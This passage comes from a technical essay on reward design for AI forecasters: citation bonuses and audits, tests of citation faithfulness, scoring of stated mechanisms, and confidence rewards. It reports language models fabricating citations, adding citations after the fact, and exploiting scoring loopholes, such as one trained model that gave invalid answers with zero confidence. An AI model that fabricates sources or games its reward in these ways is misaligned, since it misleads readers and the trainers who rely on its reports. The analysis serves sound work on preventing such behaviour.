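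None of these rules gives the forecaster a reason to show its sources. A citation bonus is meant to do that, and it can be small because citing a page that a language model has already opened takes almost no extra work.

### Making invented citations unprofitable

Suppose a citation earns a bonus of 0.05 and an auditor checks one in ten. If the auditor finds that a citation is invented, the forecaster loses the bonus and pays a fine F. The forecaster can cite a real source, which costs k to find, invent one, or cite nothing:

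- Real citation: 0.05 − k
- Invented citation: 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1F = 0.045 − 0.1F
- No citation: 0

The fine for inventing a source has to exceed 0.45 before the forecaster does better by citing nothing. A smaller fine also discourages real research. With a fine of 0.20, an invented citation is worth 0.025 to the forecaster, so it won't look for a real one if the search takes effort equivalent to a loss of more than 0.025.

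If the bonus is β and the chance of catching an invented citation is a, the fine must exceed β(1 − a)/a. With a bonus of 0.05 and one citation in a hundred audited, that is 4.95, about five times the worst possible Brier loss. Training software that limits rewards to between −1 and 1 couldn't impose such a fine. When an auditor reliably checks every citation, any fine is enough. A program can open every link with little effort, so it makes sense to do that and use random audits only for checks that require careful reading.

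Auditors also make mistakes. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared a citation-checking pipeline, built around a language-model judge with web access, with hand-checked labels and found that it caught 78% of the invented citations. At that rate, the minimum fine in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.59. Suppose the auditor also wrongly flags one real citation in five. A real citation then earns only 0.037 on average, before the cost of finding it. The general formula, at the minimum fine, is

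expected payment for a real citation = β(1 − f/r)

where r is the share of invented citations that the auditor flags when it checks them and f is the share of real ones. The audit rate cancels out, so auditing more often doesn't help. Only a more discriminating auditor does.

False alarms may also be more common in some fields than in others. Naboulsi's judge sometimes couldn't check a citation because the page was paywalled or blocked access. In one large batch, it left 3.6% of medical citations unresolved, compared with 2.2% of those from other sciences. Penalizing forecasters for unresolved citations would teach them to cite whatever is free to read, so these citations should earn neither a bonus nor a penalty.

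The judge also changed during the study. Partway through 31,980 judgments, the share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the material had hardly changed. A designer can catch such drift by including in every batch some citations already known to be real or fabricated.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), which deals with forecasts that influence their own outcomes, models an audit that is more likely to detect a larger misreport. Citation audits probably work the same way. A missing page is obvious, but a summary that changes "may rise" to "will rise" is easy to miss. If an auditor checks one citation in ten and notices a quarter of such overstatements in the citations it checks, the fine would have to exceed 1.95.

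### Four checks on a citation

The table uses the forecast of 62% for China's youth unemployment to show what a forecaster can get away with at each level of checking. Each row assumes the designer also enforces the checks in the rows above it.

| Check | How to do it | What can still earn the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Open the link | Citing the statistics bureau's home page for a figure that isn't there |
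| It says what the record claims | Compare the claim with the page | Citing a true but irrelevant fact, such as July's steel output |
| It bears on the question | Ask whether the fact should change a reader's probability | Settling on 62% first and then finding pages that fit |
| It moved the forecast | Remove the evidence and see whether the forecast moves | Searching only where agreement is likely |

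A forecaster that faces only the first check has no reason to invent pages, but it can still invent what they contain. It can also cite every page it opened, since each is real and listing it takes no extra work. The resulting list of citations may look better researched than an honest one with a single relevant source.

A citation can pass the first three checks and still misrepresent how the forecaster reached its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a model that correctly names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document that agrees. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and added a matching citation afterwards. The difference matters more for a forecast, because a reader who believes that the July figures produced the 62% will expect the forecast to change if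 those figures are revised. If the model added the citation afterwards, the forecast may not change.

### Does asking for sources produce fake ones?

Naboulsi published the study's hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine in equal parts. A third were about well-known works, and a third were about obscure ones with fewer than 50 citations. The remaining third had no correct citation because Naboulsi wrote them about works that don't exist.

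Naboulsi put every question to twelve openly available language models, taken from three model families at four stages of training. The base version in each family had learned only to predict text. The three post-trained versions had gone through successive rounds of training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Each question was asked in four ways: with no further instruction, with a request for at least two citations, with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, and with a request for a long answer that did not mention sources.

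The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | No further instruction | Asked for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the gap exceeds 40 points in all three subject areas. Naboulsi's original procedure gave a gap of 33.5 points because it accepted any citation that a database appeared to confirm. Naboulsi checked 20 of those citations by hand and found that only 12 were right, so the 47.8-point figure comes from a corrected procedure that judged them again.

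Base models rarely cited anything, so their low figure doesn't mean that they were careful. In one family, 5% of the base version's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final version's. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference fell to 41.5 points, mainly because one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for sources. The rise among post-trained models stayed almost the same, at 39.8 points.

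Requests for citations might produce longer answers with more room for mistakes, but length doesn't fully explain the increase in fabricated citations. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers to the long-answer prompt and in 74% when asked for sources, a gap of 28.4 points (12.6 under the original procedure).

The number of citations explains a good part of the difference in fabrication between base and post-trained models. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was, so a model that cites more has more chances to fail. Holding the number of citations fixed reduced the odds ratio between the two groups from 6.75 to 2.28 in the fifteen-model analysis.

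Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would reward this behaviour, with a simple preference model whose only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It had no information about whether the citations were real. Naboulsi trained it on answers from one group of models and tested it on a different model family, where it scored the final version's answer above the base version's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was 52%, close to chance, so the plausible-looking details had very little effect beyond the number of citations.

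One of the main predictions failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent citations because they are rewarded for it, post-training should raise fabrication most on obscure works, where a real citation exists but is hard to recall. Fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but it rose about as much on well-known works. The twelve-model study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

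The study can't show that rewards cause fabrication, because Naboulsi compared finished models and never changed a reward during training. Post-trained models may just follow instructions more closely, and a model that is told to give two sources but can't look them up will invent them. Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of the first post-training stage, in which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences, which counts against a simple reward explanation. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered from memory, so the percentages don't carry over to current forecasters that search the web.

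Requiring two sources is risky when a model may not have two, and a grader that counts sources will score a model that invents them above one that doesn't. When the prompt stated that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Forecasters should likewise be able to record "no source found" without a penalty.

### Citations added after the answer

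A search engine gives the model real pages to cite, which reduces the need to invent sources, but it doesn't ensure that the model used the pages it cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a model a question and five passages, and required it to cite one passage after each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from the answer onto the end of a passage the model had not cited, and asked again.

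In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. They did not move without the added words, so the tampering caused the change. Anyone who opened the altered page would have found the right words there and might well have accepted the citation.

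The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a page even when the rest of the page is irrelevant. A forecaster that has already settled on 62% could likewise cite any page that contains the phrases in its rationale. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite one once the words are in it, so the test doesn't prove that one original citation in seven was false.

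Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None did detectably better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test could reliably detect differences of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. They also chose the passages in advance, whereas the agents had learned to search for their own.

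Khan and Bhuyan propose using the tampering test as a training penalty. The trainer would add the words, run the model again and lower its reward if the citation moves. This requires no judge, but because they always put the words at the end of a passage, a model might learn only to ignore endings. Varying the position would make that harder.

### Training search agents on their citations

Citation rewards can improve accuracy when they are tied closely to the answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions that require several linked searches, such as identifying a film from its director's birthplace and an award that its lead actor later won. Before training, a language model split each question into simple statements. The agent earned credit for a statement if it named the people or things involved, cited pages that supported the statement,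 and connected the statement to the final answer through other supported statements.

The last condition prevents an agent from earning credit by naming any director born in the right town and citing a page that proves it, even if that director had nothing to do with the film. To discourage bulk citation, Zhang and colleagues also counted at most 20 cited addresses per answer.

A correct answer earned 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the share of its statements that it supported. A wrong answer earned nothing, however good its citations. The table gives average accuracy on four search benchmarks for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model.

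| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.3% |
| Correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Citation weight 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Citation weight 0.3 | 36.6% |
| Citation weight 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Weight 0.3, without the connection check | 31.9% |
| Weight 0.3, with credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

These results come from runs that allowed the agents twice as much text as in training. At the training length, rewarding correct answers alone did improve on the starting model, and the citation reward added another 5.1 points. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the citation reward added 2.6 points at the training length and 6.0 at double that length.

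Rewarding only correct answers taught the agents to take shortcuts. On a sample of questions that every version of the larger model answered correctly, the average number of supported statements, out of about 10, fell from 6.2 to 5.3 with this reward but rose to 6.6 with the citation reward. Agents trained with the citation reward kept searching to confirm an answer, while the others tended to stop once they had a plausible one.

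Giving credit to wrong answers did the most damage. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above average. If most attempts fail, a wrong answer with tidy citations can score above average, so the agent learns to produce more like it.

This design doesn't work unchanged for forecasts, because a forecast of 62% is neither correct nor incorrect. Suppose a designer instead multiplies the citation grade by the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With a weight of 0.3 on this product and a perfect grade, a Brier-scored forecaster whose belief is 0.70 does best by reporting 0.76.

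Giving the bonus only if the forecast was on the correct side of 50% is safer. Li and colleagues found this rule best for a starting belief of 0.5, so adding it to the Brier reward keeps honest reporting optimal. The citation grade must not depend on the reported probability, and a report of exactly 50% should get half the bonus. This rule makes the reward noisier, because a well-sourced forecast of 30% gets nothing for its citations if the event happens.

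### When sources have to support the forecast

A judge who rewards forecasters for citing sources that support their forecast can push their probabilities toward 0% or 100%, even if every citation is real. News articles and reports usually argue that something will or won't happen, and few argue that it has a 60% chance. An article arguing that youth unemployment will stay above 18% strongly supports a forecast of 90%, supports 70% less strongly, and doesn't support 50%.

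Suppose the judge adds a bonus of 0.02 × |2p − 1| for each supporting page. This is the earlier bonus for decisiveness, with a weight that grows with the number of pages. Under the Brier score, each page moves the best report another 0.02 away from 0.5, so a forecaster who believes 0.70 and cites five pages scores best by reporting 0.80, even if all five are reprints of one agency story.

The same bonus encourages the forecaster to leave out contrary evidence. When the forecaster gives a 70% chance that unemployment will rise, citing an article that predicts a fall earns nothing, and may lower the grade if the judge thinks the article weakens the case. The reader then sees five articles predicting a rise and none predicting a fall, which makes 70% look too cautious even if it is the forecaster's honest probability.

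It is better to ask the forecaster for the strongest source for Yes and the strongest source for No, with the same reward for each whatever probability it reports. The judge should grade whether each page is accurate and relevant, not whether the two together justify the probability. Pages that rest on the same original report should count as one source.

When a question has no good source on one side, the forecaster should be able to write "none found" without gaining or losing points. This lowers the bonus on lopsided questions, but it doesn't distort the probability the forecaster reports, because changing that probability can't create a good source for the other side.

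## How to score a stated mechanism

A forecaster who gives a 62% chance that unemployment will exceed 18% gets the same score whether they cite new graduates or factory layoffs as the cause, because the score depends only on the probability and whether the rate exceeds 18%.

### What outcomes can't tell apart

More data doesn't always show which of two mechanisms is right. Suppose half of a large group of companies announce layoffs each quarter, and share prices fall at 80% of those companies and at 20% of the others. One forecaster says that layoffs make prices fall, and another says that falling prices lead to layoffs. Both explanations imply the same probabilities for a company, which are 40% for both events, 40% for neither, and 10% for each event alone.

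A payment based on these outcomes consists of four amounts, one for each combination. The expected payment weights each amount by its probability, and the probabilities are the same under both stories. So no scoring rule can pay more, on average, for the true story than for the false one, however many quarters the designer waits. With even a tiny bonus for persuasiveness, the forecaster would earn more by giving the more persuasive story, whether or not it is true.

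The two stories imply different effects from an intervention. If the government banned layoffs, the chance of a price fall would be 20% under the first story and stay at 50% under the second. More detailed observations might also help distinguish the stories, for instance if exact dates showed that prices usually fell first. But a third story, in which weak sales cause both events, could fit those dates too.

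An experiment can test such a claim directly. Suppose a ministry uses a lottery to choose which cities get a hiring subsidy. The designer can ask the forecaster for the probability of high unemployment in a subsidised city and in an unsubsidised one, then score both. Because the lottery assigns the subsidy at random, the difference between the two probabilities is a forecast of the subsidy's effect.

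### Rerunning history in simulated worlds

Most claims about what would have happened otherwise can't be checked by rerunning the events. In 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock, a psychologist, gives the end of the Cold War as an example. Conservatives concluded that Ronald Reagan had won it, while liberals concluded that it would have ended much the same way without him.

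IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a programme called FOCUS to study such claims in simulated worlds that researchers could rerun. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured which methods produce accurate answers to "what if" questions. The researchers ran a simulation many times, with and without a change, to measure its average effect. Forecasters read a report on one run and predicted what the change would have done.

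Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One of the four simulations was the game Civilization V, with the computer playing every side. In one game the Inca had become the strongest power by turn 500, and the forecasters had to judge whether the Inca would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. Thirty superforecasters answered 100 such questions over a year. Their team finished 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of intelligence-studies students. A team that the contractor Raytheon BBN recruited from the public finished 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, and a team from Charles River Analytics did about as well as the students.

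Tetlock says that some people who knew the game well forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. In a simulated epidemic, the superforecasters beat the epidemiologists who had advised them. An expert-sounding mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster can predict what a change would do.

FOCUS produced less evidence on whether writing out a mechanism helps. Raytheon BBN's process had forecasters draw up a causal model with at least five factors before they gave any probabilities. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville et al., 2021) tested ways of combining the resulting forecasts, but it didn't compare forecasters who drew up a causal model with forecasters who didn't.

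Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) apply the same approach to language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. To score a forecast about an intervention, they copy a saved game, make the change, let the game run on and compare the forecast with the result. In two pilots, they turned a civilization into a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered worlds better when they knew about the change.

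The improvements were modest. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average Brier reward of −0.169 on the ordinary questions and −0.165 when the question mentioned a condition that changed nothing. Its forecasts for the altered world, with the switch to a republic, were still poor, averaging −0.360, which is worse than the −0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues present the pilots as demonstrations and warn that skill in Freeciv may not carry over to the real world.

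### Turning a mechanism into probabilities

For a question about the real world, a designer can score the parts of a mechanism that will become observable. Suppose the event E is that a central bank cuts its interest rate by December, and the forecaster expects this to happen because inflation will fall. The designer defines a step M, that October's inflation figure is below 3%, and asks for three probabilities:

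- P(M) = 0.40
- P(E given M) = 0.80
- P(E given not M) = 0.15

Together the three forecasts imply P(E) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.41. The designer pays the Brier reward on the forecast of M, and then on the forecast of E given M if M turns out to be true, or given not M if it doesn't.

| What happens | Chance | Reward on M | Reward on E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, then E | 0.32 | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
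| M, but not E | 0.08 | −0.36 | −0.64 | −1.00 |
| E without M | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.7225 | −0.8825 |
| Neither | 0.51 | −0.16 | −0.0225 | −0.1825 |

If inflation stays above 3%, the designer cancels the 0.80 forecast, and the forecaster neither gains nor loses reward for it. Honesty remains optimal because the forecast affects the reward only when M occurs, and in those cases 0.80 is the best report. Counting the forecast as wrong whenever M fails would be a mistake, because the forecaster would then do best by reporting 0.32, the probability that M and E both happen.

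Cancelling the forecast when M does not occur weakens the incentive to report honestly. Misreporting 0.80 by 0.10 lowers the expected reward by 0.01 if M occurs, but by only 0.004 overall, because M has a 40% chance. Any bonus attached to that forecast therefore distorts it more, and the earlier formula for the distortion under the Brier reward becomes λb′/(2P(M)). With a slope of 1 and a λ of 0.02, the distortion is 0.01 for a forecast that always counts, 0.025 at P(M) = 0.40, and enough to push a forecast of 0.80 to 1.00 at P(M) = 0.02. A designer can increase the reward for conditional forecasts on unlikely steps, but has to set the increase without using the forecaster's own P(M), because otherwise the forecaster would have a reason to misreport P(M) too.

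The designer should score all three probabilities, not just the 0.41 they imply. A forecaster scored only on the total could submit 0.90, 0.44 and 0.14, which also give 0.41 but describe a very different mechanism. The forecaster must also have no influence over M. Here its expected loss on E is 0.16 if inflation falls and about 0.13 if it doesn't, which gives it a slight incentive to keep inflation high.

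These probabilities also show how much the stated step matters. The forecaster expects a Brier reward of −0.242 on E without knowing whether M happened and −0.141 with that knowledge, so M accounts for about 42% of the uncertainty. If both conditional probabilities were 0.41, the inflation story would have no bearing on the forecast, however well written it was. Even a large difference between them doesn't prove that lower inflation causes rate cuts, since a recession could produce both.

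### Who chooses the steps

A forecaster that chooses its own steps will avoid informative ones. Adding the inflation step lowers its expected total reward from −0.242 to −0.381, while adding a near-certain step, such as the bank holding its scheduled October meeting, barely lowers it. Adding 1 to every score makes the rewards positive, but each near-certain step then earns nearly a full point, so the forecaster gains by listing dozens of them.

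The designer can avoid both problems by choosing the steps, or by letting the forecaster choose them and rewarding only improvement over another model's forecast for the same step. Under the Brier reward, the expected improvement is the square of the gap between the forecaster's belief and this reference forecast. A certain step, such as the meeting taking place, then adds no reward because the reference forecast also gives it a probability of 1. The forecaster gains most from steps on which it has unusual information.

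Separate steps also help when many questions depend on one hidden cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a hidden fair coin determines whether every flip in a long series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. The calibrated forecast for each flip is 1/2, with an expected log score of −0.693. A forecaster that always says 2/3 has an expected score of −0.637 if the true chance is 2/3 and −0.868 if it is 1/3. It does worse on average, but in a long contest either it or a rival that always says 1/3 will almost certainly beat the calibrated forecaster. Asking for P(heads) under each outcome of the hidden coin lets the calibrated forecaster report 2/3 and 1/3 without betting on either outcome, provided that someone eventually reveals the hidden coin.

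Another way to structure a mechanism is to start with a base probability and adjust it. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built an agent that chooses a suitable statistical model, such as one for share-price movements, and calculates a base probability with it. The agent then lists relevant factors that the model leaves out and gives each one a multiplier for the odds. For example, a base of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and two factors with multipliers of 1.5 each raise the odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. If both factors describe the same news, only one should count and the answer is 50%, so the agent has to merge factors that share a cause.

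With this structure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned an average Brier reward of −0.123 on questions from one prediction market and −0.087 on questions from another. A GPT-5.4 agent that searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose scored −0.134 and −0.103. The structured agent also beat the market prices on both sets of questions. Adjusting the base probability improved the forecasts in every setting that Cao and colleagues tested. Nobody rewarded the agent for its explanations, so a structured mechanism can improve forecasts without a bonus. These results don't validate the individual multipliers, because 2.25 and 1 would have produced the same 60% as 1.5 and 1.5.

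### Why detail misleads

Each step added to a story makes the whole story less probable. If each of six steps has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all six happen is 53%. At 80% each, it is 26%. The forecast event may still be likely, because it can happen in other ways. In the interest-rate example, the inflation route to a cut has a probability of 0.32 and the other routes add 0.09.

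People often judge a story more probable when it has more detail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active former philosophy student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance of a break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations, and another gave a higher estimate for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break.

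Explaining an event can also make it seem more likely. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a patient's case history and explain why the patient later did something, such as attempting suicide. Even after learning that the researchers had invented the event, these participants still judged it more likely than people who hadn't explained it. A forecaster that has to write a mechanism for Yes but not for No might similarly give Yes too high a probability, even without a reward from a judge.

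The Linda problem is a poor test of language models because it appears in their training data. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 model solved the famous version when given an altered one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev 500 times on the original problem and 500 times on an edited version with the same logic. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version.

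In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probabilities of overlapping events in fresh questions about share prices. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. For example, one model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that couldn't both occur, but 0.8167 to the two combined. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys both ranges and sells the combination makes 0.011 per unit staked whatever the share price does.

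This guaranteed profit, averaged over many sets of questions, ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. The models' average Brier rewards differed much less, from −0.197 to −0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. For the most coherent model, adding questions about two shares together raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the average profit on the basic questions. Including a news headline in the prompt also raised the profit considerably, and irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. These results suggest that extra context can disrupt a model's probabilities even when it adds no useful information, though they don't directly test the conjunction fallacy.

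Step-by-step instructions also made the answers less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar told the model to count past price movements, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply judgement, the guaranteed profit rose sharply. When they supplied the proportions instead, the profit fell. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' approach of letting a program do the arithmetic.

A designer can run this kind of check on a forecast record before anyone knows the outcome. If the forecaster submits the three probabilities above but a headline forecast of 60%, the record is inconsistent, because the parts imply 41%. A penalty for such inconsistencies leaves honest reporting optimal, since honest probabilities fit together and aren't penalized. But a forecaster can also choose parts that fit any other headline forecast, so passing the check doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

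Asking for the opposing story is an easy precaution against one-sided explanations. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts that ask what chain of events led to an outcome and what chain prevented it. Cao and colleagues describe the gains from prompting alone as limited, so a designer shouldn't expect this to add much accuracy, but the opposing story shows the reader the case against the forecast. To test whether one-sided stories shift a particular model's forecasts, a designer can compare its probabilities on the same questions with only a Yes story, only a No story, and no story.

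### What WorldReasoner measured

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scored mechanisms against what later turned out to matter. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and the rest from news stories. An agent answers as of an earlier date, usually halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, and a filter hides every article published after that date. The agent submits an answer with a probability, its sources, a written rationale and, in some settings, a graph of dated events with arrows from causes to effects.

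Chi and colleagues report three scores and don't combine them:

- **Outcome:** accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers, along with the Brier and log scores.
- **Evidence:** the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a reference collection for that question.
- **Reasoning:** the share of the five most important events in a reference graph that also appear in the agent's graph.

An AI program builds the reference graph after the question resolves. It collects articles, explains how the outcome came about, turns the explanation into events and rates each event's impact. An event in the agent's graph matches a reference event if their wording is similar and their dates are within seven days of each other.

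Six models answered a subset of 120 questions. For each model, Chi and colleagues excluded questions that had opened before its training data ended, leaving 525 model-question pairs. The Brier column averages the six models' results, weighted by each model's number of questions, and covers only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

| Setting | Accuracy | Brier reward | Key events found | Sources in reference |
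|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.7% | −0.243 | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | −0.252 | 4.9% | – |
| Search | 68.8% | −0.205 | – | 62.9% |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | −0.223 | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | −0.188 | 14.4% | 68.4% |

Adding a causal graph to search lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, or 23 answers out of 525. The Brier reward worsened for all six models, though by only 0.001 for GPT-5.4. The log score improved for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o and worsened for the other four. Asking for a graph clearly didn't make these agents more accurate and probably made them slightly less so.

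The 9.8% figure is harder to interpret. Agents that only searched submitted no graph, so nobody knows how many key events they had identified. The fair comparison is with the 4.9% for graphs drawn without search. It shows that searching improves a graph, but it doesn't show that drawing a graph improves the reasoning. The matching rule is also strict, and a looser comparison of meanings raised the figure to 14.2%. Agents with live web access answered 88.8% of the questions correctly but still found only about 10% of the key events.

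The reference graphs also contain errors. Human reviewers checked 492 events and accepted 68.3% of them. They rejected 23.0% as invented, wrongly dated or missing from the cited source, and couldn't settle the rest. They didn't check every arrow between events, so the reference is weakest on causation. The program also has to keep adding causes until it has produced more than ten events and cited at least twenty articles. That is an odd requirement for a question that resolved No because little happened.

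Chi and colleagues measured these scores but didn't train any agent on them, so their results don't show what rewarding a match would do. Some of the measures would be unsafe as rewards. The measure for finding key events doesn't penalize irrelevant ones, so an agent could improve its score by adding more events to its graph. On multiple-choice questions, the Brier score uses only the chosen answer and its stated confidence. An agent could choose an answer with a 5% chance of being right, state 5% confidence and expect a Brier score below 0.05, where 0 is best. It would usually be wrong, but only the accuracy score would show that.

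### Grading against hindsight

In the setting with search and graphs, correct forecasts found 10.8% of the key events, compared with 8.0% for incorrect ones. This gap could appear without better reasoning, because the reference graph explains the outcome that happened. A forecaster that predicted Yes will mostly have described events leading to Yes, so it will match more of the reference if Yes happens, even if its reasoning was no better than that of a forecaster that predicted No.

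This becomes a problem if the scoring rule rewards explanations that match the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of Yes is 0.55, and an explanation earns 0.05 if the side it supports turns out to be right. Explaining Yes earns 0.0275 on average and explaining No earns 0.0225, so the forecaster explains Yes. At a belief of 0.45, it would explain No. Readers would get opposite explanations for two nearly identical forecasts, and neither explanation would include the considerations on the other side.

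The scoring so far doesn't distort the reported probability, because the forecaster can attach the Yes story to any p. It can once the judge requires the probability to fit the story. If a Yes story counts only with a forecast of at least 70%, a forecaster who moves from 0.55 to 0.70 loses 0.0225 of Brier reward and gains 0.0275, so the forecaster reports 0.70. Under a softer rule, where the judge multiplies a bonus of 0.1 for a matching Yes story by p, the best report rises only to about 0.58.

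As with citations, it is safer to ask for a mechanism for each possible outcome. The judge grades only the mechanism for the outcome that happens, and a good match earns 0.05 either way. The expected bonus then doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster reports, and the reader gets the case for each outcome.

Even then, the grade depends on one program's explanation of the past, and people who disagree about causes can usually explain the same outcome, as they did with the Cold War. A better method is for the designer to fix a list of dated events before the outcome is known, and for the forecaster to give a probability for each. A proper scoring rule can grade those probabilities when the dates arrive, so nobody has to decide afterwards which events were important.

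## How to ask for confidence in addition to a probability

A designer can score the probability of a dated event once the date arrives. Whether the designer can also score a confidence rating depends on what the rating means. On the question about China's youth unemployment, the word "moderate" beside the forecast of 62% could describe:

- how extreme the forecast is, since 62% leans only slightly towards Yes
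- the chance that the forecaster's chosen answer, "Yes", is right
- how firm the 62% is, or in other words how far more evidence might move it

Many systems use the first meaning. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) defines confidence as the distance between the probability and 0.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a commercial model, Jev Choice, whose confidence field rescales its highest probability so that an even spread gives 0 and certainty gives 1. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 62% gets a confidence of 0.24. This is |2p − 1|, the bonus for decisiveness from the earlier worked example, so rewarding this field distorts forecasts in the same way. Without a reward the field does no harm, but readers could calculate it themselves from the probability.

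On a yes-or-no question, asking forecasters how likely "Yes" is to be right adds nothing to their forecast, because the answer is the same probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) illustrates this with an event that has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60% and another says 100%. Both predict Yes, so they are right equally often, and only their probabilities show that the second is overconfident.

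### Confidence in a chosen answer

Some questions have too many possible answers to give each one a probability. If the question is who will win next year's Nobel Peace Prize, a forecaster can name one candidate and state the chance that the name is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes a reward for this kind of record:

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose the answer has a chance π of being correct. The squared term makes c = π the best confidence to state, and the expected reward is then π − π(1 − π), which equals π². Because π² rises with π, the forecaster does best by naming the likeliest candidate and stating its confidence honestly. This is the paper's main theorem.

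Without the reward for correctness, the forecaster could get a perfect score by naming Napoleon with a confidence of 0, the same loophole as in the WorldReasoner benchmark's Brier score. Even if a correct answer earned 0.5 instead of 1, naming Napoleon would still have a higher expected score than naming any candidate with less than a 50% chance. The paper proves that with the Brier term, the reward for correctness has to be at least 1.

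Replacing the Brier term with the log score reopens the loophole. The table shows the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly when a correct answer earns 1.

| Chance π that the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

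With the log score, a forecaster expects a better score from naming Napoleon than from naming any candidate whose chance of being correct is below about 65%. Paying 5 for a correct answer lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite payment removes it, because the log score's penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited. If the designer restricts the stated confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999, a payment of 7 is enough to remove the threshold.

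The researchers tested this on a toy task. A language model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. After training with the log version, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. After training with the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, and its confidence was well calibrated. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the model trained with the log version did not learn to give invalid answers. It answered 59.5% correctly, slightly less than with the Brier version. Training therefore doesn't always teach a model to exploit a loophole, but a model trained on HotpotQA with the calibration term alone did learn to exploit it, and its accuracy was 0.

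The main experiment compared rewards and instructions on HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter model. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Reward in training | Told to analyse its uncertainty? | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 |
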